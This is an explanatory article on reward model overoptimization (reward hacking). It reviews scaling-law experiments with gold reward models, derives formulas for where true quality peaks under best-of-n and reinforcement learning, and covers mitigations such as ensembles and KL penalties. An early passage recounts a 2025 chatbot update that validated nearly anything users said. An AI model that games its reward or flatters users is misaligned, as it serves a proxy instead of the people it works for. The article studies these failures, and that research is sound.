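# How the onset of reward overoptimization scales with reward model and policy size

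## Reward models, optimization budgets and the peak in true quality

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can arise when developers train a language model to score well on a learned stand-in for human judgment. People can't grade every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers usually improve for a while. With enough further training, the scores keep rising but the answers stop improving and often get worse. The point at which this happens depends on how good the reward model is. Since 2022, researchers have measured how that point shifts with the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data used to train it, and the size of the language model.

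One case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that validated nearly anything users told it, then withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert traces the failure to a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other rewards in training. The update had done well on OpenAI's offline benchmarks, and users in trials had preferred it. Only some expert testers had said that it "felt off".

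### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer researchers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r, for a given prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in this form:

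P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the answer the person chose. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice with a low predicted probability changes the scores more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss for summaries of Reddit posts.

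The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any predicted choice, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary and researchers have to fix it by convention. This matters when they compare the scores of two reward models.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The policy is the model that writes the answers, and the proxy is the reward model that stands in for true quality. The simplest way to optimize a policy against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

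*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the field's founding study, gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. With n = 100, it selected a muddled answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90. The larger search had found an answer that the proxy badly overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

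Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm, commonly PPO, makes the high-scoring answers more probable before the next round. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this is partly to keep the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training. Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the preference pairs themselves.

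### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually measure how much a policy has been optimized by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each possible answer's new probability and its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a policy with just two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Under best-of-2 the bad answer comes out only if both draws are bad, so its probability drops to 1/4 and that of the good answer rises to 3/4. The KL divergence is then

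0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

However large n becomes, the divergence in this example cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because that is the divergence of a policy that always gives the good answer.

For language models, researchers normally skip the sum and use a formula that depends on n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.00 at n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that much of the literature had wrongly treated it as exact. In the two-answer example at n = 10, it gives 1.40 nats when the true figure is 0.69. If no answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the error is small when every answer is very unlikely. The formula therefore works well for a policy that writes whole paragraphs, which will rarely produce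 the same one twice, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

Because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, best-of-n soon becomes impractical for further optimization. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute and adds about four nats, so anyone who wants to go much further uses reinforcement learning.

### The peak, and why a model replaces the human raters

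The rise and later fall in quality is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but higher proxy reward no longer means higher quality.

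Stiennon and colleagues measured an early version of the curve with human raters. They optimized policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

True quality does not always rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every pair of answers correctly, so selecting on it can never do systematic harm. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n, given some regularity conditions, expected true reward changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall,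 fall and then rise, or fall from the outset.

Finding out which curve a given proxy produces, and where it peaks, takes so many measurements that using human raters is too expensive. The comparisons for the summarization study alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and a scaling study has to collect new comparisons for every reward model size and amount of data, often to detect small differences.

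Gao and colleagues got around this by replacing the people with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies alone, and had the gold model score the results. Because the gold model can easily grade any number of answers, they could measure the whole curve. The method is still used with bigger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

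A gold model's scores only stand in for true quality. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers was one about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). Gao and colleagues note that their method leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human judgment. To guard against the peculiarities of a single gold model, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged the scores of two gold models built on different base models. They also checked these against judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with the gold models on about 86% of pairs.

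### Four things to read off the curve

Imagine a policy whose gold reward starts at 0, climbs to 1.0 at 6 nats and has dropped back to 0.6 by 12 nats, at which point the proxy score stands at 2.5. At least four separate facts are contained in that description:

- The onset of overoptimization, meaning the amount of optimization at which gold reward peaks, is 6 nats.
- The peak height is 1.0.
- The decline after the peak is 0.4 over the next 6 nats.
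- The proxy-gold gap at 12 nats is 1.9.

Discussions of whether a reward model is "robust" often conflate these measures, though one can change without the others. In one of Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, but the gap between proxy and gold reward kept widening. Gold reward failed to match 7% of the gain in proxy score at step 50 and 39% by step 600. Across all their pairings of policy and proxy, the final unmatched share ranged from 41% to 66%, while gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. A large gap is therefore poor evidence of a large fall. The flat stretch may also be poor evidence about the proxies, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to the penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. With a strong penalty, a run may end before gold reward starts to decline.

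The proxy that produces the higher peak in true quality can produce lower quality later in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two policies, each trained against a language model judge whose verdicts serve as the proxy. One judge was trained for the job and the other was used off the shelf. With the trained judge, the policy's gold rating reached 802.8 at step 320 but fell to 501.5 by step 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy kept rising. With the untrained judge, the gold rating was 542.3 at step 460, its highest value, so comparing the policies only at that step would make the untrained judge look better.

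The gap is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point and units are arbitrary. Wahi's constant-offset proxy, for example, can have a gap of any size without doing damage. The gap is meaningful only once both scores are on a common scale, and even then Wahi suggests reporting how much it has grown since optimization began, alongside the two scores.

### A later decline or a different one

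If giving the imaginary policy a better proxy only delays the decline, the new gold curve is the old one stretched to the right. It peaks at 12 nats, is back to 0.6 at 24, and keeps falling. The fall per nat is half as steep as before, but only because the whole curve is twice as wide. Rescaling the new curve horizontally to align the peaks, and adjusting for any difference in height, makes the two curves coincide.

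If the better proxy changes the shape of the decline, no such rescaling will make the curves match. Gold reward might peak and then level off, fall slightly and settle well above its starting point, or never fall at all. With a strong enough optimizer, a decline that is only delayed still leaves the policy worse than it began, while a curve that levels off limits how much gold reward is lost.

Telling the two cases apart requires data from well beyond the peak. In either case, an experiment that stopped at 12 nats would record only a rise under the better proxy.

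### Which axis the peak sits on

So far the horizontal axis has been KL divergence. Researchers also plot gold reward against the number of training steps, the number of samples n, or the proxy score, and the onset can look quite different depending on the axis.

Sometimes the difference is arithmetic. Under best-of-n, a peak that moves from 5.9 to 10 nats has moved by a factor of 1.7 in KL and a factor of sixty in samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a peak that comes twice as late in steps comes about four times as late in KL. (Their fitted scaling laws use the square root of KL, written d, as the variable.)

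A nat of KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization under every method. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically began to lower true quality at around 10 nats, a distance that best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples to cover. But reinforcement learning gains less reward per nat over much of that distance. Stiennon and colleagues observed that human raters judged policies from the two methods to be similar in quality when their average proxy scores were equal, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the two methods' true quality curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. Part of the explanation is that a policy can change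 in ways that affect neither reward nor quality but still add to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

Policy size also affects how quickly KL grows during training. In the same experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less far in KL than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of training steps. If the gold reward for both policies peaked at the same KL, the larger policy would therefore peak at a later step, and a researcher who compared them only by training step would conclude that it overoptimizes later.

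## Reward model size: experiments with an artificial gold standard

Earlier researchers had noticed that heavy optimization makes answers worse, but the paper that Gao and colleagues published on 19 October 2022 was the first to vary the size of the proxy reward model systematically and fit formulas to the results. With these formulas, one can calculate by hand where the gold reward peaks, how high it gets and how it declines afterwards. But the formulas assume a particular shape for the decline, which limits what the experiments can show about larger proxies.

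### The 2022 experiments

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The 6-billion-parameter gold model was a reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations, so it could already follow instructions before they optimized it against any proxy. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 labeled pairs and used the rest as a test set.

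In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend. They optimized the policy against the proxies with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty on KL divergence.

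Afterwards, the researchers made the scores comparable by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaling the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means that the policy's answers score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than before optimization.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R under best-of-n followed the formula

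R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β to the data. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly a growing loss pulls it back down. Multiplied out, the best-of-n formula is α√KL − β × KL. The gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence and the loss grows in direct proportion to it, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain however small β is. In the reinforcement learning formula, the loss grows more slowly but still eventually exceeds the gain.

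Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out candidates on their data, without a theory that predicted them. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the new results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was a modest extrapolation despite the sixtyfold increase in n, because d increased only from about 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and compared it with the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

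The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. The researchers also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law almost the same as the logarithmic formula, so they kept the simpler version.

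Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy, and β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β again fell. These trends were roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count. Researchers can therefore estimate the gold reward curve for a proxy size they haven't tried, at least within the range of the experiment. The linear trend in β can't continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size, and the gold reward would then never peak.

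In separate experiments, the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of preference data, and the KL divergence at the peak hardly changed with the size of the policy.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak is the point where the slope of R is zero. Under best-of-n, the slope with respect to d is α − 2βd. Setting this to zero gives the position of the peak, d*, and putting d* back into the formula gives its height, R*:

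d* = α/(2β), R* = α²/(4β).

The onset in nats is d* squared, or α²/(4β²). One figure caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as α/(2β), but that expression is the value of d at the peak. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5 with a value of 0.625, a quarter of what the caption's expression would give. The error would not affect relative comparisons between proxies if α were the same for all of them, because the peak's height would then be proportional to its position. Under best-of-n, however, α changes with proxy size.

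For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1), R* = βd*.

The table applies these results to some invented coefficients. They are illustrations, not values from the paper.

| Method | α | β | Onset (nats) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.25 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |
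| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 |

Halving β under best-of-n quadruples the onset in nats and doubles the peak height. When the onset moves from 6.25 to 25 nats, the number of samples needed to reach it rises from about 1,400 per prompt to about 200 billion. Nobody could draw that many samples, so with the better proxy a researcher would only see the gold reward rise.

Under reinforcement learning, the onset is even more sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. Cutting β by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, nearly quadruples the onset, and halving it from 0.30 to 0.15 would push the onset to about 84,000 nats. Small errors in estimating β can therefore cause large errors in forecasting the onset. A researcher who estimated β at 0.25 when it was 0.30 would expect the gold reward to keep improving for almost 300 nats after it had started to fall.

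### The same curve at every size

If a larger proxy only delays the decline, the fitted curves for small and large proxies should coincide once the axes are rescaled. Gao and colleagues did not apply this test to their formulas, but the test requires only a change of variable.

Let u = d/d*, so that u is 1 at the peak for every proxy. Under best-of-n, substituting d = uα/(2β) into the formula gives

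R/R* = 2u − u².

Under reinforcement learning, log d equals log u + α/β − 1, and the formula becomes

R/R* = u(1 − log u).

Neither result contains α or β, so once the axes are rescaled, all proxies that follow the best-of-n formula have the same curve, and all proxies that follow the reinforcement learning formula share a different one. The next table shows what fraction of the peak gain the policy has at different distances.

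| KL divergence, as a multiple of the onset | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | far below zero | 0% |

The policy's gold reward falls back to its initial value at exactly four times the onset under best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times the onset under reinforcement learning.

A lower β therefore brings a later peak, a higher peak (if α stays the same) and a gentler decline. In the best-of-n illustration, a policy that goes 10 nats past its peak loses 0.23 of gold reward with the weaker proxy and only 0.04 with the stronger one. The stronger proxy's curve is the weaker one's on a larger scale, so the smaller loss is not a separate advantage.

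The formulas also can't describe a gold reward that falls a little and then levels off, because for any β above zero, the fitted curve eventually drops below zero and keeps falling. If a larger proxy did make the gold reward level off, the fit would probably give a low β, and the only sign of trouble would be a growing gap between the curve and the data beyond the peak.

The formulas fitted well over the range that Gao and colleagues measured, which is some evidence about the shape of the curve. For best-of-n, though, that range ended at 10 nats (60,000 samples), so a policy reached four times its onset only if its gold reward peaked at 2.5 nats or earlier. With better proxies, the peak comes later, and the last part of the decline is an extrapolation.

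### Repeats with open models

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models, so other researchers could not rerun their experiment exactly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models. They used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold reward curves changed with proxy size much as in the original, though they call the reproduction qualitative.

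With clean labels, the researchers had difficulty seeing any decline under best-of-n. Computing limits held them to at most 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips. To make the decline visible, they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training pairs, which is also roughly how often human labelers disagree. If clean labels put the onset close to or beyond 8.4 nats, the 2022 formula would predict this difficulty.

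Coste and colleagues also trained five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In one comparison without label noise, the proxy with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. Chance differences between proxies of the same size can therefore affect whether overoptimization appears, so comparing sizes using only one proxy of each could easily mislead.

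During reinforcement learning, the policy changed more slowly when trained against the largest proxy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, so the researchers extended those runs from 3,000 steps to 6,000. At a fixed number of steps, a policy trained against a large proxy may look less overoptimized partly because it has changed less.

Several later studies used the same general design, mostly to test remedies:

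- *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a policy and a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters each, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under standard PPO, gold reward rose and then fell.
- Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against three sizes of proxy and compared their own method with five existing ones. Most of the existing methods overoptimized.
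- Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, found that with a standard 1.1-billion-parameter proxy the gold reward rose early and then collapsed, even with a small KL penalty.

| Study | Proxy parameters | Gold model parameters | Gold reward with existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion | 6 billion | Rises, then falls |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 million, 44 million, 1.3 billion | 7 billion | Rises, then falls; hard to see under best-of-n without label noise |
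| *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | Rises, then falls |
| Dai and colleagues | 774 million, 1.1 billion, 2.7 billion | 8 billion | Overoptimization with most methods |
| Fu and Xue | 1.1 billion | 13 billion | Rises early, then collapses |
| Wang and colleagues | About 1 to 1.7 billion | Two of 8 billion | Levels off under a KL penalty |

The decline has appeared in several families of models. The smooth trend in β is less well supported, because the later experiments are poorly suited to measuring it. Dai and colleagues' three proxies, for example, came from three different model families (GPT-2, TinyLlama and ShearedLlama), so any difference between them could be due to family rather than size.

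The choice of model family can matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues trained three proxies on the same 20,000 pairs, one built on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 86.6% accuracy on new pairs. Two built on 1-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, reached about 79%. The Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 pairs to match them. It was less than twice their size, so differences in pretraining probably account for much of its advantage.

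Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same human preference data as the proxy, whereas Gao and colleagues' 2022 gold model produced the proxy's training labels. A fall in Fu and Xue's gold reward therefore means that the larger model's scores stopped agreeing with the smaller model's, though both were trained on the same data.

A proxy can also improve without getting larger. Fu and Xue trained a proxy with several parallel sets of internal weights, then merged them so that it was the same size as a standard proxy. The gold reward peaked higher than with the standard proxy and, although it still declined afterward, ended much higher too.

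Coste and colleagues used an ensemble of five proxies trained on the same data from different random seeds. They gave each answer either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Gold reward did not decline under best-of-n within 12,500 samples with either method, and its final value was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. These gains came on top of the benefit of using a larger proxy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because all the members of an ensemble sometimes made the same mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similarly partial benefit from repeating the cycle of reward modeling and policy training.

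With some of these remedies, the gold reward never declined during the experiment. *APLOT* (2025) used 8-billion-parameter proxies and a 27-billion-parameter gold model, and with its modified proxy training the gold reward rose steadily over the whole best-of-n range. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to stay within that range, but the gold reward may peak a few nats beyond it.

Some of the fall in β in the 2022 experiments may come from larger proxies being more similar to the gold model. The largest proxy was half the gold model's size and belonged to the same family, and a proxy as large as the gold model, trained on enough of its labels, could in principle reproduce it almost exactly. A larger reward model would not necessarily come to resemble human judgment in the same way. The best guard against this growing similarity is a gold model much larger than any proxy. Aouad and colleagues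 used one more than 17 times the size of their largest proxy, but they set out to measure how peak height depends on the amount of data, not how the onset depends on proxy size.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again through overoptimization. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy because it only selects among that policy's samples. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, reinforcement learning also needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The β for one method therefore can't be compared with the β for the other, and reinforcement learning isn't safer just because overoptimization starts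 at a higher KL divergence.

Comparing nats across studies can be just as misleading. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio. This is a reasonable approximation when the two policies are similar, but it counts a log ratio of 10 as 50. Their plots run to 150 on this scale, which is not equivalent to 150 nats of ordinary KL divergence.

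Gold reward declines when the policy moves too far from its starting point, and a penalty on KL divergence discourages that movement. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of several strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalized policies stopped moving sooner, but their gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

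This result puzzled some readers. Under an online post by leogao, the paper's first author, one commenter pointed out that two policies with different proxy scores at the same KL divergence can't be the same policy, so the gold model must have scored them equally. The commenter also argued that the result should not hold for a large, well-trained proxy. Such a proxy would closely resemble the gold model, so a higher score from it should mean a higher gold reward. One guess, offered in reply, was that the penalized runs, which take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, exploit the proxy further during those extra steps. If so, the difference would disappear as proxies improved.

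The researchers were less confident in this result than in their others. They had also seen it in other environments, but it did not appear with some other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, and for reasons they did not know, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Later experiments mostly fit the comparison with early stopping. Coste and colleagues trained a single proxy on noisy labels and could prevent the decline with a penalty alone, but the weight they needed (0.2) substantially reduced the final gold reward. A weight of 0.01 was enough with their two cautious ensemble methods, and it barely reduced the final gold reward. Fu and Xue used the same weight with a single standard proxy, and the gold reward still collapsed. Dai and colleagues compared several penalty strengths and found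 that the penalty kept the gold reward rising only while the policy stayed near its starting point.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their gold curves were flat because the penalty held the policy back, and an exploratory run gives this explanation some support. When they lowered the penalty weight to 0.001, gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. The differences are small, however, and each weight had only one run.

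### Do α and β measure different kinds of failure?

Gao and colleagues suggested that the two coefficients correspond to two ways a proxy can mislead. They borrowed these categories from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects.

The regressional effect arises when the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise. Some answers then score highest partly because of the noise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy score. Under standard assumptions about the noise, however, the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues linked this effect to α. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, and the difference between their slope and α would show how much of the optimization goes into selecting noise.

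The extremal effect arises when optimization produces answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length, and a policy that keeps making its answers longer will eventually pass the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to be mostly responsible for β. If so, the steady fall in β with proxy size means that larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more robustly.

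Dai and colleagues found direct evidence that proxies score unfamiliar answers inaccurately. They collected the answers that policies wrote during reinforcement learning and separated those that resembled the proxy's training data, token by token, from those that didn't. They then paired each answer with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. The two models' rankings matched on 75.9% of pairs when the new answer was familiar and on 58.1% when it wasn't. Unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on. When Dai and colleagues changed the training to discourage unfamiliar tokens, the proxy score and the gold reward both kept rising.

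These results support the idea that unfamiliar answers cause much of the decline, but they do not establish that β measures this effect and α measures the other. Another commenter on leogao's post objected that there was no reason for Goodhart effects to separate neatly into the terms of a formula. According to the reply, the part of the regressional effect that fits the assumptions about noise can be separated cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry".

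The interpretation of α also depends on proxy scores rising in a straight line, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for these scores. They look almost straight on a plot but curve slightly, and a linear formula fitted them poorly. The formulas that worked for the gold reward consistently predicted proxy scores that were too low at high KL divergence. As a result, the 2022 study offers a way to predict the onset and the peak height, but not the size of the proxy-gold gap.

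The reinforcement learning formula gives another reason for doubt. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the gold reward equals α regardless of β. Since α is the same for every proxy size, all the fitted curves pass through one point, at a KL divergence of 1 nat. If the researchers had measured KL divergence in bits, the curves would have crossed at a different value of d, and the same data would have given an α that changed with proxy size. It is hard to see how α could measure one particular kind of failure if the choice of unit determines whether it varies with proxy size. The best-of-n formula avoids this problem, because changing the unit only multiplies α and β by fixed factors.

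## Preference data: experiments and a bound on how far optimization can go

Developers can also improve a proxy by training it on more preference comparisons, as Gao and colleagues found in 2022. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published a formula for how the peak height grows with the number of comparisons and proposed a rule for how far to optimize against a proxy given that number.

### The 2022 data sweep

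In their main data experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied only the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. With more data, the policies reached higher gold rewards and overoptimized less.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Past that point, larger proxies generally improved faster as the data grew, but they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. The researchers were unsure whether this result would hold elsewhere, because some of their other internal findings contradicted it. The threshold probably depends on the pretrained model, since Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 proxy was already fairly accurate with 3,000 pairs.

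The threshold might have arisen because small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps. To check this, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The table shows their validation losses. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
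| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Training the proxies for three more passes over the old comparisons didn't change the gold reward, but adding 6,000 new comparisons raised it substantially.

α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, so the 2022 study gives no reliable way to calculate the onset for untested dataset sizes.

Gao and colleagues suspected that size and data might matter only through their combined effect on validation loss. If so, a small proxy with a lot of data and a large proxy with less data would be equally robust whenever their losses were equal. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward under best-of-n with 1,000 samples and found what they called weak evidence for this. The plot uses only one point from each curve, at about 5.9 nats, so two proxies that match there could still peak at different places. Coste and colleagues'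 results count against a strict version of the hypothesis, because in one of their comparisons the proxy with the worst validation loss was the one that didn't overoptimize.

Khalaf and colleagues later varied the amount of data in a similar setup. They trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, with clean labels and with 25% label noise, using four random seeds per combination. Overoptimization was more apparent with less data. But in some runs with large datasets, gold reward fell as soon as optimization began, so a large dataset did not guarantee a usable proxy.

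### A model with a limited number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues studied the question theoretically. Their model has a large collection of possible answers, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is a suitable reply to a given prompt with probability p. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt, but if p is 0.001, a comparison collected for one prompt will rarely involve an answer that suits another.

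The training data consists of M pairs of answers, each with a label for the preferred one. Whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the prompts that will come up later. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the labels, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed K nats. Its gain is its average gold reward minus μ.

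The main theorem states that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The budget and the data therefore each set a limit on the gain, and the lower limit applies.

### Why the budget limits the gain

Answers with very high rewards are rare in a Gaussian distribution, so a policy has to move a long way from its starting point to produce them reliably. The proof makes this precise by comparing the optimized policy with the starting policy, in three steps:

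1. Under the starting policy, the reward R of the chosen answer is unrelated to the choice. By a standard property of the Gaussian distribution, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is then at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive number t.
2. A general inequality from information theory relates averages under two policies. For any quantity f, the average of f under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. With f = t(R − μ), this becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
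3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, so one can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Gains of one, two, and three standard deviations thus require at least 0.5, 2, and 4.5 nats of KL divergence, respectively. This bound accounts for the square-root term in the 2022 scaling law for best-of-n.

### Why the data limits the gain

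The second limit is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so a policy that picks one of the others gets μ on average and gains nothing. Any gain has to come from answers that appear in the comparisons and suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these.

The best case is a policy that always picks the answer with the highest gold reward among them. The expected maximum of a set of Gaussian draws grows very slowly with the size of the set. To show this, let Z be the amount by which the best available answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) can't be larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the available answers, because Z is either zero or one of the terms R − μ. The average of that sum is at most 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).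 Taking logarithms and again choosing the best t gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This argument doesn't depend on the proxy's size, its training method, or noise in the labels. Noise doesn't matter because the argument allows for a policy that always picks the best of the compared answers, and even perfect labels couldn't support a better policy.

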